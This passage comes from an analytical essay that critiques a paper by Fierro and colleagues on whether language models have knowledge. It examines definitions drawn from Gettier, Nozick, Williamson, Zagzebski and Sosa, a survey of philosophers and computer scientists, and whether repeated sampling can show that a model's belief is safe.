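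Under greedy decoding, Llama answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition.

To test for j-knowledge, Fierro and colleagues asked the model for a step-by-step explanation. The model compared the platypus with the definition of a mammal, and they accepted this as a justification. They also concluded that the model has p-knowledge, because the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is true most of the time.

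All three verdicts can be disputed. "Mammals do not lay eggs" contradicts the other answers only if it means that no mammal lays eggs. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, and Llama's longer explanation described monotremes as mammals that lay eggs. A better question would have been whether all mammals give birth to live young.

When a model explains its answer in response to a separate prompt, the explanation shows that it can produce good reasons, but it may not have used them to answer the original question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between having good reasons and using them with the example of Ingrid, who ignores strong evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and instead believes it's dangerous because she sees a black cat.

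The verdict on p-knowledge seems to be based on the wrong probability. It relies on how many mammals lay eggs, but the definition concerns how likely the model is to know the relevant consequences.

### Does knowing a fact include knowing what follows from it?

A set of beliefs is logically closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. Nobody's beliefs are like this. If they were, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem.

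The ban on conflicting beliefs is even stricter. In standard logic, an impossible statement implies every other statement, including that platypuses are not mammals. Someone confident that 17 × 24 is 418, when it is 408, would therefore have no tb-knowledge. Fierro and colleagues propose testing only a sample of consequences, and p-knowledge requires only the relevant ones, which is more reasonable.

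The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* distinguishes closure under entailment from a weaker principle, closure under known entailment, which applies only when the person knows that one proposition follows from another. Gettier relies on a similar principle about justification, that if Smith is justified in believing P and deduces Q from it, he is justified in believing Q.

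These weaker principles help with the question about the tenth king of Nepal. A model that stores the order of the kings has information that implies the answer. Unrestricted closure implies that the model already believes the answer. Gettier's principle applies only once the model has worked the answer out, for instance by listing the kings while thinking. On that view, thinking can give a model knowledge it didn't have before, even though the information was already in its parameters.

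The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* explains that tracking conflicts even with closure under known entailment. Having hands implies not being a handless victim of a demon who makes you believe you have hands. Your belief that you have hands tracks the truth, because you would have noticed if you had lost them in an accident. But a victim of the demon would also deny being one, so your belief that you are not a victim doesn't track the truth. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject tracking. If tracking is right, though, a model that fails a question about a consequence of a fact may still know the fact.

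### Whose definitions are these?

Two of the attributions are wrong. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Nozick, but the essay they cite has the same title as the one in which Nozick accepts Gettier's objection and defends tracking. They also say that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, but Gettier wrote in 1963, eighteen years before Nozick published his theory, and the philosophers he named were Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. So their five definitions leave out tracking, even though they cite one of its main defenders.

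Fierro and colleagues are less accurate about Williamson. They describe his view as relativist, so that whether p is true depends on the agent. But the paper they cite, *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view*, criticises relativism about truth and accuses its wilder supporters of blustering incoherently. The "knowledge bank" is closer to Fodor's belief box than to anything in Williamson. Wright (2017), in *The Variability of 'Knows'*, describes knowledge on Williamson's view as a basic kind of attitude, which is quite different from a store of sentences. In the formal version, Fierro and colleagues also drop the rule that whatever is known is true, which Williamson insists on.

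The translation of Zagzebski also omits an important requirement, that the model reach the truth because of its truthfulness. Fierro and colleagues retell her example of a conscientious judge who convicts a man on fabricated evidence. Somebody has accidentally swapped the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. Zagzebski denies that this is an act of virtue, because the judge succeeds by luck. But v-knowledge requires only a true belief and caring only about the truth. The judge has both, so the definition doesn't exclude the case.

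### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Respondents read an invented story in which scholars had argued for decades that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and a scientist then proved it. They rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement.

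| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| g-knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| v-knowledge | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The virtue definition ranked first among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists. It is also one of the hardest to test in a model, since nobody has established what intellectual virtue would be in a neural network. The strong rejection of g-knowledge is not much evidence against Williamson, because g-knowledge isn't his view.

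Two further questions asked about language models directly:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do they have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Can they have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

On the first question, about 35% of each group gave neither answer. The other options included saying that the question is too unclear or that there is no fact of the matter.

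If these were random samples, the 95% range for the share who think models know things now would be about 5–23% for philosophers and 21–50% for computer scientists, so the difference is probably not just chance. But Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so either group may be atypical of its profession. The answers also date from 2024, and opinions may have changed as the models have.

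The wording of the statements also causes problems. The one for p-knowledge used the word "useful", which may have made some people think that all knowledge must serve a practical goal. The one for tb-knowledge left out logical closure, which the definition requires, so philosophers who rejected it may have been rejecting plain true belief.

### Is repeated sampling a test of safety?

A belief is safe if the person holding it could not easily have been wrong. Repeated sampling seems to test for the same thing in a model, because it changes the prompt slightly and counts the wrong answers. By this comparison, a HighlyKnown fact looks safe, while the Toledo fact looks unsafe because PaLM 2-S could easily have answered "Belmopan".

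The comparison works only for strict thresholds. SliCK classifies a fact as Known if even one of 170 answers is correct, so the label shows that the model can be right but doesn't rule out that it could easily be wrong.

Even with a strict threshold, sampling doesn't test safety as Sosa defines it. His condition covers only situations in which someone holds the belief in question, and requires the belief to be true in all of them. The capital of Toledo District stays the same throughout the test, so the model is right whenever it answers "Punta Gorda". When it answers "Belmopan", the mistake doesn't count, because the model is giving a different answer from the one being tested. Someone who merely guesses that 17 × 24 is 408 also meets the condition, because that belief could not have been false.

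A broader condition avoids this problem by also excluding a belief if the same method could easily have led to a different, false answer. Sampling can test for this, at least over a chosen set of prompts. The test is close to Nozick's second condition, since it checks whether the model would still answer correctly in slightly different situations where the fact is the same.

Sampling leaves the fact itself fixed. *Modal Security* (2020) points out that a belief can be unsafe because the fact could easily have been different and the person would have believed the same thing anyway. Suppose Belize had almost moved the capital of Toledo District shortly after PaLM 2-S finished training. Had the move gone ahead, the model would still have answered "Punta Gorda", but no number of samples could reveal how easily that answer could have been wrong.

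Sampling also leaves the training text fixed. If d stands for a version of the text that the model might have learned from, its overall chance of being wrong is

P(wrong) = Σ_d P(d) · P(wrong | d)

Suppose a model learned the capital from a single careless website, whose author had a 50% chance of naming the wrong town. The model repeats the website's claim in 98% of its answers. The author was right, so we measure an error rate of 2%. If the author had been wrong, almost all the answers would have been wrong. The overall chance of error is therefore about 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 = 51%. The answer looks safe when we vary only the prompt, but it is correct only because an unreliable source happened to be right. If a dozen independent sources all named Punta Gorda, a mistake in one would probably have made no difference, and the low error rate would be better evidence of safety.

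If a falsehood is common in the training text, a model may give the same wrong answer 170 times, even when the prompt changes. Only the tester's reference answer then prevents it from counting as knowledge. If the reference contains the same mistake, the criterion will label the wrong answer HighlyKnown. Consistency measures how firmly the model has learned an answer, so we need separate evidence that the answer is true.

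Researchers could train several models on different versions of the text, as they already can with text about invented people. If the answer changed whenever the text did, it would track the text, but researchers would still have to find out whether the text would change if the facts did.

We also have to decide which prompts are nearby. If we count prompts that contain false answers, as some of Simhi and colleagues' prompts do, many answers about ordinary facts count as unsafe. As with the Michael costume, the definition of safety doesn't settle this. Williamson accepts that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can tell whether their belief is safe. If he is right, we can't use sampling to settle a disputed case without first taking a view on it. Researchers can still state which prompts they used and report how often the model failed.

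### Can a model know something from testimony?

Most people learn the capitals of distant places from testimony, or what others say or write. A reader of a good encyclopedia can know the capital of Toledo District without visiting Belize. Training is also a kind of exposure to testimony, so it may seem unfair to deny that a model knows the capital just because it has never seen the town.

Reliabilists can most easily count this as justification. If the training text is mostly right about a subject and the model mostly repeats it, the process mostly gives true answers. But the process is hard to specify. PaLM 2-S was far more reliable about where things were created than about where people were educated. The same answer can come from a reliable or an unreliable process, depending on whether we describe the process as "recalling a well-documented fact" or "answering questions about obscure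 places". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects reliabilism about people too.

Internalists will object that a model usually has no evidence for a recalled fact because it can't tell where it learned the fact, though most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France either. A more important difference is that people can distrust a careless source when they first read it. Fierro and colleagues suggest using a probe to test whether a model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training data. We would also need to show that the model gives the reliable data more weight, since it could represent the difference without using it.

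When the evidence is in the prompt, researchers can test directly whether a model responds to it properly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) does this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

If evidence E is equally likely whether or not hypothesis H is true, then P(E | H) = P(E), and learning E should not change the probability of H. The models were highly confident and accurate when given true evidence, but irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, and conflicting evidence made their responses inconsistent. Their confidence therefore depended partly on something other than the strength of the evidence. This doesn't show that facts learned in training lack justification, but it makes a model's confidence a poor guide to whether its answer is justified.

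Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks how errors get corrected. The people who wrote the training text may have checked measurements, consulted records and fixed mistakes. A model can inherit the results, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. But after training ends, the model's answers can't change in response to a new discrepancy with the facts unless the model has a live source such as search, a sensor or the results of running code. For example, a laboratory instrument and a text-only model might both report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. Repeated weighing and calibration can expose an error in the instrument's reading, but the model may have written the number only because such numbers are common in laboratory reports.

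This is a good reason to trust the instrument more, but a live connection can't be necessary for all knowledge. Someone who has spent a month in a cabin without news still knows the capital of France. Reynolds doesn't claim that a connection is always necessary, since the paper is about predicting where models will succeed or fail, not defining knowledge. But the longer the person stays in the cabin, the less we should rely on them for facts that change, and the same goes for a model without search.

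*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or knowledge in the human sense but still asks whether their statements have enough support. If a model with no access to tracking data says a package will arrive on Tuesday, the statement is unjustified even if the package does arrive then. We can apply this standard to PaLM 2-S without deciding whether it believes anything. The model names Punta Gorda after one set of examples and Belmopan after another, without any sign of doubt. It overstates its support both times, although one of the answers is right.
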